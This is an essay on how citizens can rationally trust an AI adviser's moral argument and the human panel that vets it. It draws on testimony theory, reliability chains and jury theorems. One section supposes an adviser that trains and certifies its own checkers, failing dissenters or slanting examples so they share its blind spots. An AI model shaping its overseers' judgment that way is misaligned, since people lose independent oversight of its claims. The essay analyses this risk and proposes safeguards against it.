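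Ines can't tell from her own point of view which row of the table she is in. She could at least look for advisers whom people with different moral views also respect. If a religious conservative and a secular socialist both think that Oskar reports arguments fairly, he is less likely to have won them over by flattering a prejudice they share with Ines. This wouldn't help with a prejudice that the whole country shares.

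### Borrowing a track record from checkable fields

Nguyen defines a cognitive island partly by its isolation, so one way to show that ethics isn't one would be to find a link between it and a subject where ordinary people can check the results. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how scientists decide which colleagues to trust. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions on the same subject. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists whom she has already assessed directly.

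Nguyen extends this to whole fields. Most people can't assess particle physics, but they can see that nuclear reactors produce electricity. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics to build them, so the reactors give everybody some reason to trust the physicists.

It is hard to find a practical test for moral theories like the one a working reactor provides for physics. Engineers and doctors don't use moral theories to make their machines and medicines work, so the success of those machines and medicines isn't evidence for any moral theory. Parts of the adviser's argument can be checked, though. Computers can check any theorems it contains, and if it forecasts pension costs, Ines could look at how accurate Marta's earlier forecasts were. But this would give her reason to trust Marta about theorems and pensions, not about the premise that extra lives make the world better.

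Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on advanced AI, has proposed taking ways of reasoning that succeed on verifiable questions and applying them to unverifiable ones. Bentham's Bulldog describes the plan in *Can AI do philosophy?* Developers would train many highly capable AI systems to reason in different ways. Some would give great weight to intuitions and others little, and some would favor simple theories while others put more weight on fitting every observation. The developers would then find out which systems did best at mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and use those systems to answer the unverifiable questions.

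The country could also use the plan on people, by giving all 200 a year of forecasting tournaments and logic puzzles and appointing the top five. It would very likely get a better panel than by choosing at random. People who ignore evidence against their views, or who are right only half the time when they feel 95% sure, would do badly in the tournaments and would probably read moral arguments badly too.

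Bentham's Bulldog raises the main objection himself. The right way to reason about checkable questions may be wrong for uncheckable ones, and in ethics a person may need the correct starting intuitions, which good reasoning can't supply. Suppose two AI systems differ only in that one treats the badness of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion as evidence against any theory that implies it, and the other doesn't. They would make the same weather forecasts and prove the same theorems, so they would tie in the contest, but they would give the country opposite advice.

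Bentham's Bulldog replies that human intuitions often go wrong because of known biases, such as failing to grasp large numbers, and that a superintelligent system would presumably not have these biases. This is a fair point about some intuitions. A person who finds 10 billion barely worthwhile lives worse than 10 million excellent ones might be failing to imagine 10 billion. But she might also be correctly seeing that no number of barely worthwhile lives could make up for losing the excellent ones, and anyone who calls her reaction a bias would already need to know that she was wrong.

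He also suggests combining the answers of several winning systems and putting the most trust in what they agree on. Their agreement would be good evidence if they had reached it separately, but weaker if they had all absorbed the same intuitions from the same human writing. He claims only that the plan comes about as close to the right answers as anyone is likely to get. He gives about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

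Ines therefore needs a way to give a borrowed track record some weight without letting it decide everything. Benjamin Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a "total evidence" view, on which an AI system's output is one more reason to add to those a person already has. Some philosophers hold that a recognised authority's judgment should replace a person's own reasons, but Lange argues against treating AI systems this way. He thinks the total evidence view would help people keep their own skills and notice when a system is unreliable.

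If Ines started from even odds and relied only on the reviewer whose endorsement multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 4.5, she would be 82% confident that it was sound. If her horror at the 10 billion lives first led her to think the argument twice as likely to be unsound as sound, the endorsement would bring her to odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%. If the adviser had picked the draft most likely to win the reviewer over, so that the endorsement multiplied the odds by only 1.3, Ines would end up at 39% with the same initial doubt and should vote no.

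She must avoid counting the same thing twice. The panel has known about the 10 billion lives for two years and endorsed the argument anyway, so an objection based on a simple misunderstanding should carry no extra weight. A considered moral conviction may carry some, because the panel's expertise in following the argument doesn't obviously make its convictions better than hers. On the total evidence view, she also still needs to know whether 4.5 or 1.3 is nearer the truth. The view covers how to use evidence about the panel's reliability, but she has to find that evidence elsewhere.

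### Two old procedures for choosing a moral authority

Religious communities have dealt with a version of Ines's problem for centuries, because most believers can't work through scholars' arguments about what their religion requires. Two of their solutions are especially detailed.

Catholic theologians developed the first, called probabilism, in the late sixteenth century. It addressed what a believer could safely do when learned opinion was divided over whether an act was a sin. In 1577 Bartolomé de Medina, a Dominican at Salamanca, wrote that the believer may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. "Probable" here meant roughly "worthy of approval", and an opinion could qualify through good reasons or through the support of doctors of theology. Some later writers held that the support of a single doctor of sufficient standing was enough.

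Blaise Pascal ridiculed the doctrine in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), where an amiable Jesuit explains it to an increasingly alarmed visitor. The Jesuit recites a long list of recent authorities with outlandish names, and the visitor asks whether all these people were Christians. The Jesuit is also delighted by how convenient the doctrine is. If one serious doctor can make an opinion safe, and the doctors disagree, then people who want to do opposite things can each find a doctor who permits what they want.

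Pascal opposed the probabilists and chose the laxest examples he could find. Probabilists claimed only that a person who followed a doctor's opinion was not to blame, even if the opinion turned out to be false. That is a reasonable thing to tell an anxious believer when experts honestly disagree. But popes came to share some of Pascal's worries. In 1665 Alexander VII condemned the idea that an opinion in a modern author's book counts as probable until Rome rejects it, and in 1679 Innocent XI condemned the idea that even a slight probability is always enough to act on.

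Innocent also condemned the view that a judge may decide a case by the less probable opinion. A judge's mistakes affect other people, so a clear conscience isn't enough. Ines is voting on a policy that will affect ten million people, so her position is closer to the judge's than to the worried believer's. Among the 200 people who can follow the argument, she could almost certainly find one to support whatever she wanted to do. An AI system that can write a learned case for any opinion would make Pascal's objection even stronger.

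The second procedure comes from Twelver Shia Islam, where taqlid, or emulation, means following a qualified jurist's rulings on practical matters without examining the proofs. A believer who isn't a jurist should either emulate one or act cautiously enough to satisfy every serious opinion. Most authorities add that where jurists differ, she should follow the most learned, so she needs some way to identify him.

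Manuals of Shia law, such as Ali al-Sistani's, typically give a believer three ways to identify the most learned jurist. She may judge for herself if she has enough learning. She may rely on two upright people who are competent to judge, provided that two others of the same standing don't contradict them. Or she may rely on the jurist's reputation among scholars, if it is so well established that she is confident he is the most learned.

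This procedure makes it harder to shop around for a convenient answer, because a believer is supposed to look for learning. It also answers Cholbi, because it relies on someone in between who may be less learned than the jurist but knows enough to compare him with his rivals. Ines could copy the second method by choosing two of the 200 whom everyone considers honest and asking them which colleague understands the argument best. She would withhold her trust if two equally respected colleagues disagreed.

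Shia jurists can compare one another's learning because they broadly agree on what a jurist should know, chiefly the Quran, the reported sayings of the Prophet and the imams, and the methods for deriving rulings from them. A jurist may think that a rival has ruled wrongly and still recognise his greater skill. Moral philosophers share no such body of sources. Even with shared sources, Shia believers end up following different jurists, several of whom may have large followings at once. That works for questions about prayer or fasting, where each believer can act on a different ruling, but the country needs a single population policy.

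Taqlid is also limited to practical rulings. Believers are supposed to accept the foundations of the faith, such as the existence of God, on grounds of their own. A citizen like Ines could usefully adopt the same division, deferring to the 200 about what follows from the premises while making up her own mind about the premises.

### How people judge moral advisers in experiments

Citizens may use none of these methods, and psychologists have begun to study what they do instead. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, they analysed answers from 1,008 people in the United Kingdom who read about dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In one dilemma, people hiding from enemy soldiers could smother a crying baby to avoid discovery. In another, someone could divert poisonous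 gas from a room with several people to a room with one.

After saying what they would do, participants saw a recommendation from either a trained human expert or an AI system. The adviser either supported the killing for the greater good or opposed it because killing is simply wrong. Both kinds of adviser gave the same advice, but participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it again, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI were less likely to expect to agree with it again than those who agreed with a human expert, as if they thought the AI had been right by luck.

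Participants also trusted advisers more when they agreed with them. But at the same level of agreement, they trusted advisers who appealed to the greater good less than those who opposed the killing, whether the adviser was a human or an AI system. Marta may therefore find it harder than Oskar to earn trust, since the argument she defends adds up wellbeing and accepts losses for some people in return for larger gains for others. If Ines reacts like these participants, she will be inclined to distrust Marta for the kind of conclusion she reached, before considering whether Marta reached it carefully.

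People's stated trust is a poor guide to their behaviour. Landes and colleagues found that participants rated a philosopher above ChatGPT, but his advice swayed them no more than ChatGPT's did. If a government relied on public suspicion of AI to protect citizens from bad moral advice, the advice might influence them anyway.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked whether people choose an adviser for its conclusions or its reasons. They gave 121 people in the United States and United Kingdom a questionnaire about their values, and used the answers to predict which option each person's values favoured in eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation. Three chatbots then offered advice, and participants said which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

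| What the chatbot shared with the participant's measured values | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| The reasons but not the recommendation | 40% |
| Both | 31% |
| The recommendation but not the reasons | 29% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an adviser who argues for an alternative from values they already hold. That would help Ines, because such an adviser could challenge her without asking her to give up her own values. But the figures have a simpler explanation. Two of the three chatbots always recommended the option that the questionnaire predicted, and the third recommended the other. If people preferred the other option 40% of the time and ignored the reasons entirely, they would choose the third chatbot about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. When two chatbots made the same recommendation, their reasons made no detectable difference to which one people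 chose.

The participants then considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as replying to a hostile public comment or screening job applicants, and this time they could refuse all three. They did so in 12% of cases when the chatbot would only advise them, in 27% when it would draft a message for them to check, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The third of participants whose own values differed most in strength refused advice 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third whose values differed least. This last result was exploratory and came from a small sample, but if it holds more widely, the citizens with the firmest priorities would be the least likely to consult an AI adviser, whether those priorities were right or wrong.

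## How reliability falls along a chain of vouching

Suppose Ines decides to trust Marta but misses her statement on the evening news. A press officer also summarizes the statement for a journalist, an editor shortens the journalist's story, and a passenger reads it and tells Ines. If any of them made a mistake, Ines may end up believing something Marta never said.

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) explains how a belief like this can still be rational. Marta has good reasons to think the argument is sound, because she has followed it. Ines lacks those reasons, but she may have good reasons to believe that Marta has them, such as knowing that Marta spent two years on the argument and gains nothing from the policy. Hardwig thinks this can justify Ines's belief even if she could never understand Marta's reasons. Otherwise, most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and people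 would become less rational as their society learned more.

Ines's reasons, though, are evidence about Marta. Hardwig points out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson learns that an expert has evidence for it. If Oskar has found what looks like a fault in the argument, answering him takes Marta's own reasons, and Ines's trust in Marta adds nothing to them. If the experts disagree and Ines can't rank them, Hardwig says she must either suspend belief or decide on grounds that aren't rational.

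### The report chain and the credential chain

Ines could ask a certifier whether Marta has good reasons to believe the argument is sound. She would then have good reasons to trust the certifier's judgment of Marta. In Hardwig's view, she would still be relying on experts, and on more of them than before.

So Ines depends on two chains of people: the report chain, which carries the verdict to her, and the credential chain, which supports the claim that the panel is competent. The credential chain might start with a ministry, which appointed an examining board, which certified Marta.

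| | Report chain | Credential chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in it | Adviser, panel, journalist, citizen | Ministry, examining board, panellist |
| What people pass on | "The panel says the argument is sound" | "This person is competent to judge it" |
| Typical mistake | An editor drops a condition | The board passes someone who memorised the answers |
| Best check | Compare the news with the panel's statement | Test the panellist again with new questions |

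Either chain can fail while the other holds. The panel might be incompetent even if Ines hears exactly what it said, or a competent panel's words might be garbled before they reach her.

The adviser comes first in the chain of reports. Marta checks its argument rather than just repeating its conclusion, so her verdict can be more reliable than the adviser's word. The journalist can't check the argument, and from the panel onwards the verdict can only lose accuracy.

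### How fast a verdict loses accuracy

Suppose everyone in the report chain receives a verdict of "sound" or "unsound", passes it on correctly with probability r, and otherwise reverses it. Let p be the probability that the report reaching a particular person matches the panel's verdict. Her own report will match if she passes on a correct report correctly or reverses a wrong one. The probability of this is

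rp + (1 − r)(1 − p).

This number is 2r − 1 times as far from one half as p was. The panel's statement matches itself with probability 1, so after n links the probability of a match is

(1 + (2r − 1)^n) / 2.

| Links | Last report matches the first, r = 0.9 | Nobody made a mistake, r = 0.9 | Last report matches the first, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
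| 5 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

After five links that are each 90% reliable, the report is right 66% of the time, although the chance that nobody made a mistake is only 59%. The difference comes from mistakes that cancel. If the journalist turns "sound" into "unsound" and the passenger turns it back, Ines hears the right verdict. Exactly two people make a mistake 7.3% of the time, and exactly four do about 0.05% of the time. In those cases Ines is right only by luck, so by the usual standard she doesn't know what the panel said.

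Mistakes cancel less often when a report can go wrong in more ways. If the panel were choosing among ten policies, and each mistake was equally likely to produce any of the other nine, the figure after five links would be 60%. Laplace imagined twenty witnesses passing a story from one to the next, each of them right nine times in ten. He ignored cancelling and calculated that the chance that the story is true falls below one in eight. That is a good estimate for a detailed story, because a later mistake will almost never correct an earlier one.

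These figures cover only whether Ines hears what the panel decided. The panel may also be wrong about the argument. If an argument is equally likely to be sound or unsound, an endorsement from the reviewer who endorses 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones raises the chance that it is sound to 82% for anyone who hears her directly. That chance is 76% if her endorsement is reported through one link with a reliability of 0.9, and 61% if it passes through five.

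The formula also assumes that everybody is equally accurate. If they aren't, each person contributes a factor of 2r − 1, using their own r, and the least accurate person lowers the result most. With four people at 0.99 and one at 0.6, the final report matches the original only 59% of the time. If anybody simply guesses, their factor is zero, and the final report matches half the time however accurate the others are.

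### When the people in the chain favour one answer

It is less realistic to assume that people are as likely to change "sound" to "unsound" as the reverse. Newspapers, for example, may prefer a clear endorsement to a muddled rejection. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, work out what happens in chains where the two probabilities differ.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg give the example of a bacterium called Barbara. A bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if its mother did not. With ten generations between Barbara and the first ancestor, Barbara has the trait with probability 0.743 if the first ancestor had it with probability 0.7, and 0.885 if the first ancestor had it with probability 0.95. With a hundred generations between them, the figures are 0.799 and 0.801, so the first ancestor hardly matters. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call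 this effect fading foundations.

Each step multiplies the ancestor's influence by the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.95. In the report chain, the probability of hearing "sound" is r if the previous report was "sound" and 1 − r if it was "unsound". The difference is 2r − 1, so the formula for reports is a special case of theirs.

Suppose people in the news business passed on verdicts with the same probabilities as Barbara, turning 4% of rejections into endorsements and 1% of endorsements into rejections. Ines would then hear the following.

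| Links | Ines hears "sound" if the panel said so | Ines hears "sound" if the panel said "unsound" | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 4% | 25 |
| 5 | 95% | 18% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 87% | 51% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 82% | 74% | 1.1 |

At the end of a very long chain, she would hear "sound" about 80% of the time, whatever the panel had said. She might take this as strong support for the argument, but it would only reflect the habits of the people passing the verdict on.

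Bias can also make some reports more informative. Suppose people never reverse an endorsement but turn a rejection into an endorsement 10% of the time. After five links, a rejection has a 59% chance of surviving. If Ines hears that the panel rejected the argument, she can be sure that it did, since nobody in this chain turns an endorsement into a rejection. An endorsement is much weaker evidence, because it may have started as a rejection.

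Real verdicts also contain more than yes or no. Marta might report whether the argument is valid, what it assumes and where it leads. If each point has a 90% chance of being passed on at each link, and nobody restores a missing one, all three get through three links only 39% of the time. In the yes-or-no model, the headline "Panel backs more lives" would count as a perfect transmission.

### Who certifies the certifier

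In the credential chain, the fading effect of the first certifier's competence can be reassuring. Suppose a competent certifier chooses someone competent 90% of the time, and an incompetent one does so 50% of the time, by luck. The ministry chooses the board and the board chooses Marta. If the ministry is competent, Marta has an 86% chance of being competent, and if it isn't, she has a 70% chance. With two more certifiers in between, the figures are 84% and 81%, so Ines would hardly need to know whether the ministry was competent.

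Atkinson and Peijnenburg use results like this to answer an ancient sceptical argument. The sceptic asks for a reason, then for a reason for that reason, and claims that the reasons must go on forever, go in a circle, or stop at an arbitrary point. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that in most long chains the support comes from all the links together, so a person may stop once further reasons would make no noticeable difference.

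This works only for someone who knows how reliable the links are. In Barbara's case, the figures come from long laboratory research. If competent moral certifiers chose well only 60% of the time instead of 90%, Marta's chance of being competent would settle at about 56%. Without an agreed test of moral competence, Ines cannot find out whether 60% or 90% is closer to the truth.

The country's chain of credentials also quickly becomes circular. Only 200 people can follow the argument, so only the other 199 can judge whether Marta really does. Outsiders can certify her honesty, logic and general education, but the 200 have to certify one another's grasp of the argument, and Ines has to take their word as a group.

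### Copies and other ways to stop the loss

Long before anyone wrote down the formula, Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* that testimony weakens with each remove from the original truth. He was generalising from a rule in English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but not a copy of a copy. He complained that many people instead treated an old opinion as certain because one writer after another had repeated it. If a hundred newspapers reprint the panel's press release, they give Ines no more reason to believe the policy is right than the press release did.

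Locke added that a claim passed from person to person can never become more probable than the original testimony made it. This holds when people only repeat what they hear. But a journalist who was one of the 200 could read the argument herself, and her report might then be more reliable than the one she had received.

David Hume saw that the rule seemed to cast doubt on even well-established history. By his time, knowledge of Julius Caesar had passed through a great many copies, yet nobody doubted that Caesar had lived. In *Of Unphilosophical Probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume concedes that if every link were merely probable, all historical evidence would eventually lose its force. He answers that the links are all of one kind, since each depends on printers and copyists being accurate, so people who have accepted one link have no difficulty accepting the rest.

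This does more to explain why people feel sure about Caesar than to justify their confidence. After a thousand identical steps at 0.99, almost none of the original reliability would remain. Printed texts stay reliable because printers make very few mistakes that matter and readers can compare separate editions. If each copying had a one-in-a-million chance of reversing the panel's verdict, the thousandth copy would still match the original verdict 99.9% of the time.

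Reliability can also level off above 50% if accuracy improves fast enough along the chain. One of Atkinson and Peijnenburg's examples translates into error rates of 1 in 8, 1 in 18, 1 in 32 and so on. A verdict would stay at least 75% accurate however long such a chain became. Another example translates into error rates of 1 in 4, 1 in 6, 1 in 8 and so on. These improve too, but after ten links the verdict is only 55% accurate, and its accuracy keeps falling towards 50% as the chain grows.

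The country's easiest remedy is to shorten the report chain. If Ines reads the panel's own page, she no longer depends on the press officer, the journalist, the editor or the passenger. She can't follow the full argument, but publishing it helps her indirectly, because Oskar and the rest of the 200 can check the panel's account against it.

The country could also compare the end of the chain directly with its beginning. Suppose an auditor compares what citizens have heard after five links, each 90% accurate, with the panel's statement and corrects 80% of the mismatches. Accuracy would rise from 66% to 93%. Making everyone in the chain more careful would achieve the same result only if each person's error rate fell from 10% to about 1.4%.

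Even a small sample would be useful. If the auditor picked 50 news reports at random and found that they all matched what the panel had said, the country could be fairly confident that fewer than 6% of all such reports misreported the panel, though it would not know whether the panel was right.

Courts also have a procedure for chains. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove what it asserts, and courts generally exclude it unless an exception applies. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 805* (2012), an American federal court can admit hearsay within hearsay if each part meets an exception of its own. Commentary on the Tennessee Courts' *Rule 805* gives the example of a nurse who writes down what a patient told her. The court has to consider the patient's statement and the nurse's separately, because a good reason to trust the nurse's record-keeping is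 not a reason to trust the patient.

The committee note to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013) lists perception, memory and narration as the factors to consider in weighing a witness's testimony. Ines could similarly ask whether the journalist read the panel's whole statement or only the summary, whether he wrote from notes, and whether he kept the panel's conditions in the story.

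Judging each statement separately is a good way to find an unreliable one, but it doesn't measure how much reliability is lost over a long chain. Five people could each be reliable enough to pass and still produce a combined report that is right only 66% of the time. This matters less in court, because the judge decides only whether jurors may hear the evidence, and jurors can still give it little weight.

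### Where a citizen's trust can end

A perfect report chain and an honest ministry would still leave Ines relying on other people's word. The difficulty can be put as a short argument:

1. Ines believes the policy is right because of what other people have told her.
2. Their word gives her a good reason only if she has some reason to think they are reliable.
3. If that reason is also somebody's word, she needs a reason to trust that person too.
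4. So her trust must end in something she does not take on trust.
5. She can't follow the adviser's argument, so her trust does not end in her own grasp of it.

The report chain ends in the panel's understanding of the argument, and the credential chain ends in the certifiers' understanding of what competence requires. Ines has neither kind of understanding. If the argument above is right, she needs other evidence that she can judge for herself, such as who paid the panellists or whether their forecasts on other subjects came true.

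The second premise is the controversial one. Philosophers who accept it, as Hume did, are called reductionists, because they think the justification for believing testimony reduces to justification from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* distinguishes two versions of the view. A wholesale reduction would justify relying on testimony in general, while a piecemeal one would justify relying on particular pieces of testimony.

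The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to the wholesale version by pointing out that very few people have done the fieldwork needed to compare reports with facts. Ines has never checked most of what she believes about geography or medicine. Even if she had checked and found most reports true, she could not assume that every kind of report is mostly true. *Conceptualizing Credibility of Testimony* gives the example of war reports, which may be much less reliable than reports in general. Likewise, a newspaper's accuracy about football scores is poor evidence for the panel's accuracy about population ethics.

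The piecemeal version requires less of Ines, but she would still need evidence that this panel is reliable on this sort of question. She lacks that evidence because nobody has a record of correct answers to compare the panel's answers with.

Anti-reductionists side with Thomas Reid and reject the second premise because they hold that testimony, like perception, is a source of justification in its own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares trusting a speaker by default to a computer saving a file to the current drive unless the user chooses another. On this view, the hearer has no duty to look for reasons to object. Defenders can add that checking every speaker would be impossible in practice.

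This may help Ines less than it seems to, because the encyclopedia's clearest cases for default trust are matters that the speaker can easily know and has little motive to lie about, such as the time or the way to a petrol station. Its example of a claim that people do not accept by default is that property taxes are regressive, because that is controversial. A verdict on whether a country should favour more lives is at least as controversial.

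Ines can therefore separate two claims in what she hears. The first, "The panel endorsed the argument," is an ordinary report about a public event. An anti-reductionist would let her accept it, and a reductionist probably would too, since she can look up the panel's statement and has often seen newspapers report such things correctly. The anti-reductionist default doesn't clearly cover the second claim, "The policy is right," and she has no independent evidence that the panel is reliable about it. Neither school gives her an easy way to trust the panel's moral verdict, so the dispute between them matters less to her than it first appears.

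Hardwig would reply that a layperson should not substitute her own judgment for the experts'. She can raise an objection, he says, but must let the expert decide whether it is a good one, even if it still seems good to her afterwards. He makes an exception when she has reason to think the expert is biased or dishonest. This advice is sensible for step 140 of the argument but less so for its premises. Hardwig also limits his account to claims for which there is evidence.

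### Whether anyone in the chain has to know

On the traditional view, a chain of testimony can give Ines knowledge only if somebody in it knows by means other than testimony. For example, someone must have seen an accident before anybody can learn of it from the newspaper. Hardwig similarly says that a sound chain of authority has to end with a person who has the evidence.

Hardwig's own example complicates this. In 1983, 99 physicists published a measurement of short-lived particles. Building the equipment had taken about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Many of the 99 would not have known how the team got a given number in the paper. Since no one person had all the evidence, Hardwig suggests that either people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or the knower is the whole community.

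Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, reject the traditional view for a different reason. They point out that a hearer combines what she is told with what she already thought. Suppose knowledge requires at least 95% confidence, among other things. Marta is only 90% confident that the policy is right, so she doesn't know it. Ines already has good grounds for 80% confidence, and Marta's testimony is nine times more probable if the policy is right than if it is wrong. The testimony raises Ines's odds from 4:1 to 36:1, which makes her 97% confident. If her other grounds are sound, she can know that the policy is right even though Marta doesn't.

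The same reasoning can keep knowledge from spreading. If Marta knows that the policy is right but Ines starts out 20% confident of it, the same testimony raises Ines's confidence only to 69%, so she still doesn't know it, even though she has responded correctly to the evidence.

Even given Jäger and Shackel's point, a society still needs people who follow the argument. In the first case, Ines reaches 97% because she started with good grounds of her own, and Marta's testimony counts for so much because Marta studied the argument. People still have to supply the evidence, even if no single person has enough of it. If Ines's 80% came from an earlier news report about the same panel, she would be counting the panel's verdict twice.

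### An adviser that trains its own checkers

When the adviser first produced its argument, no human understood it, so the adviser probably taught the 200. Such teaching isn't suspicious in itself, since every physicist learned physics from somebody, but it becomes a serious problem if the adviser also decides who has learned the argument properly.

Suppose 1,000 people begin the course, and each judges arguments as well as the reviewer who endorses 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones. If the argument is unsound, about 200 of them will accept it and about 800 will think they have found a fault. If the adviser treats every rejection as a failure to understand, it will fail those 800, and the country's only qualified people will be the 200 or so who accepted the unsound argument.

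If the argument were sound, about 900 would qualify, and they would all endorse it too. So unanimity among the qualified has a likelihood ratio of 1 and tells Ines nothing. The number who failed tells her a great deal, because it would be about 100 in one case and 800 in the other. (In practice, people would also leave because they were bored, ill or unable to do the mathematics, so the country would need to ask them why.)

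An adviser could have a similar effect without failing any students if, over two years, it chose examples that make a premise seem natural and left out those that make it seem strange. Its students might then pass any exam on the argument while sharing a blind spot, and adding more of these students to the panel would not remove it.

If the adviser trains and certifies the panel, both of Ines's chains of vouching lead back to the adviser. Marta may still understand the argument very well, but Ines can no longer use Marta's qualification as a separate reason to trust her. The panel's endorsement might add little to the adviser's own word.

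The country can prevent much of this by separating the adviser's jobs. It could draw the students by lot from all applicants, have people who reject the argument help write the exam, and publish the reasons students gave for leaving. It could also have some students learn the argument from a rival AI system assigned to find faults in it. Whether or not Oskar's objection is correct, his case is good evidence that the exam did not simply test for agreement, because he finished the course, rejected the argument and still counts as one of the 200.

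## When several intermediaries are better than one

The country appointed five panellists because five people seem harder to fool than one. In 1785 the French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet proved a theorem that supports this idea for some groups. *Jury Theorems* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the theorem concerns a group that decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. Their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all this holds, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be.

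Suppose eleven people independently judge whether an argument is sound, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are. There are 462 ways to choose six people from eleven, so the probability that exactly six are right is 462 × 0.6^6 × 0.4^5, or 22%. Adding the probabilities for seven through eleven brings the total to 75%. The majority of a group of 101 such people would be right about 98% of the time. But if each person had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of eleven would be right 25% of the time, and the majority of a larger group would be right less often.

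### What five endorsements are worth

If a reviewer endorses 90% of sound arguments and 20% of unsound ones, their endorsement multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by 4.5. If five such reviewers make independent errors and all endorse an argument, their endorsements together multiply the odds by 4.5^5, or about 1,845. Someone who started at even odds would end up more than 99.9% confident that the argument is sound.

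Now suppose that one unsound argument in ten fools every reviewer, perhaps because it relies on a prejudice they all share. Each reviewer still endorses 20% of unsound arguments overall. If q is the chance that she endorses one of the other unsound arguments, then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × q = 0.2,

so q is 1/9. All five endorse a sound argument with probability 0.9^5, or 0.59. They all endorse an unsound one with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^5, which is barely more than 0.1. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.9, which takes someone from even odds to 86%. A single endorsement would have taken her to 82%.

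The reviewers unanimously endorse at least 10% of unsound arguments. Even if they also endorse every sound one, a sound argument is at most 10 times as likely as an unsound one to win unanimous endorsement, however many reviewers there are.

| Reviewers, all endorsing | Ratio if errors are independent | Ratio if one unsound argument in ten fools everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 7.3 |
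| 3 | 91 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 1,845 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 15 million | 3.1 |

In the last column, unanimity becomes weaker evidence as the number of reviewers rises above two. Each reviewer rejects one sound argument in ten, so all eleven endorse a sound argument only 31% of the time, while an argument that fools everyone is always endorsed unanimously. A country would get better evidence by asking only whether most of the eleven endorsed the argument, which gives a ratio just under 10.

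### Whether followers add anything

Goldman gives the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A second person's agreement multiplies the odds that the first is right by the chance she would agree if he were right, divided by the chance she would agree if he were wrong. A blind follower is certain to agree either way, so her agreement leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of a follower who agrees with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time, provided the rate doesn't depend on whether he is right.

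A second opinion counts for more if the person reached it independently, as a separate eyewitness does, or if she heard the first person's reasons, thought of objections he had missed, and found that those objections failed. If nine million citizens tell a pollster that they agree with the panel only because they defer to it, they have done neither, so their agreement counts for less.

David Coady rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2006). Alves and Posselt explain his reply in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a weather forecast may know nothing about weather but a good deal about forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record all rely on her, that is evidence that she is good.

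Jennifer Lackey defends a similar view. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates it with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. If Chad first checked the answer, or checked that Beth is good at logic, his agreement is worth something. If he would have copied anyone, he is not thinking rationally, and Lackey says this is enough to explain why his answer is worthless, without a further rule that dependent opinions don't count.

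Barnett replies that the agreement's value as evidence depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. An observer who didn't know what Chad would think of Beth learns from his copying that he found Beth reliable, but one who already knew that learns nothing new from the copied answer. This seems right, and it explains how the followers in both Coady's and Lackey's examples supply evidence about the leader.

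Most citizens have little such evidence about the panel. They can find out whether Marta is honest, but she has no record of correct moral verdicts. Nguyen adds that before anyone can count experts, somebody has to separate the real ones from the frauds.

Barnett also shows that people's judgments can be dependent even if the people have never met. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions all use the same method. Similarly, if 200 people all learned one way of thinking about populations, their agreement could count for no more than one person's judgment.

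### What independence requires

Keeping voters from influencing one another is not enough to make their votes independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, imagine jurors who think better of a defendant on sunny days. Even if the jurors never speak, one juror's vote to acquit is evidence that the sun is shining, and so that the next juror will acquit too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three kinds of shared influence: evidence, ways of thinking such as a common language or method, and conditions such as noise or heat.

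One response is to treat votes as independent once all the shared influences are held fixed. But then the other assumption of Condorcet's theorem, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, fails. When every witness is lying convincingly, for example, jurors are usually wrong. We can reasonably assume that people are right more often than not across many different cases, or that their errors are independent within one very specific kind of case, but seldom both at once.

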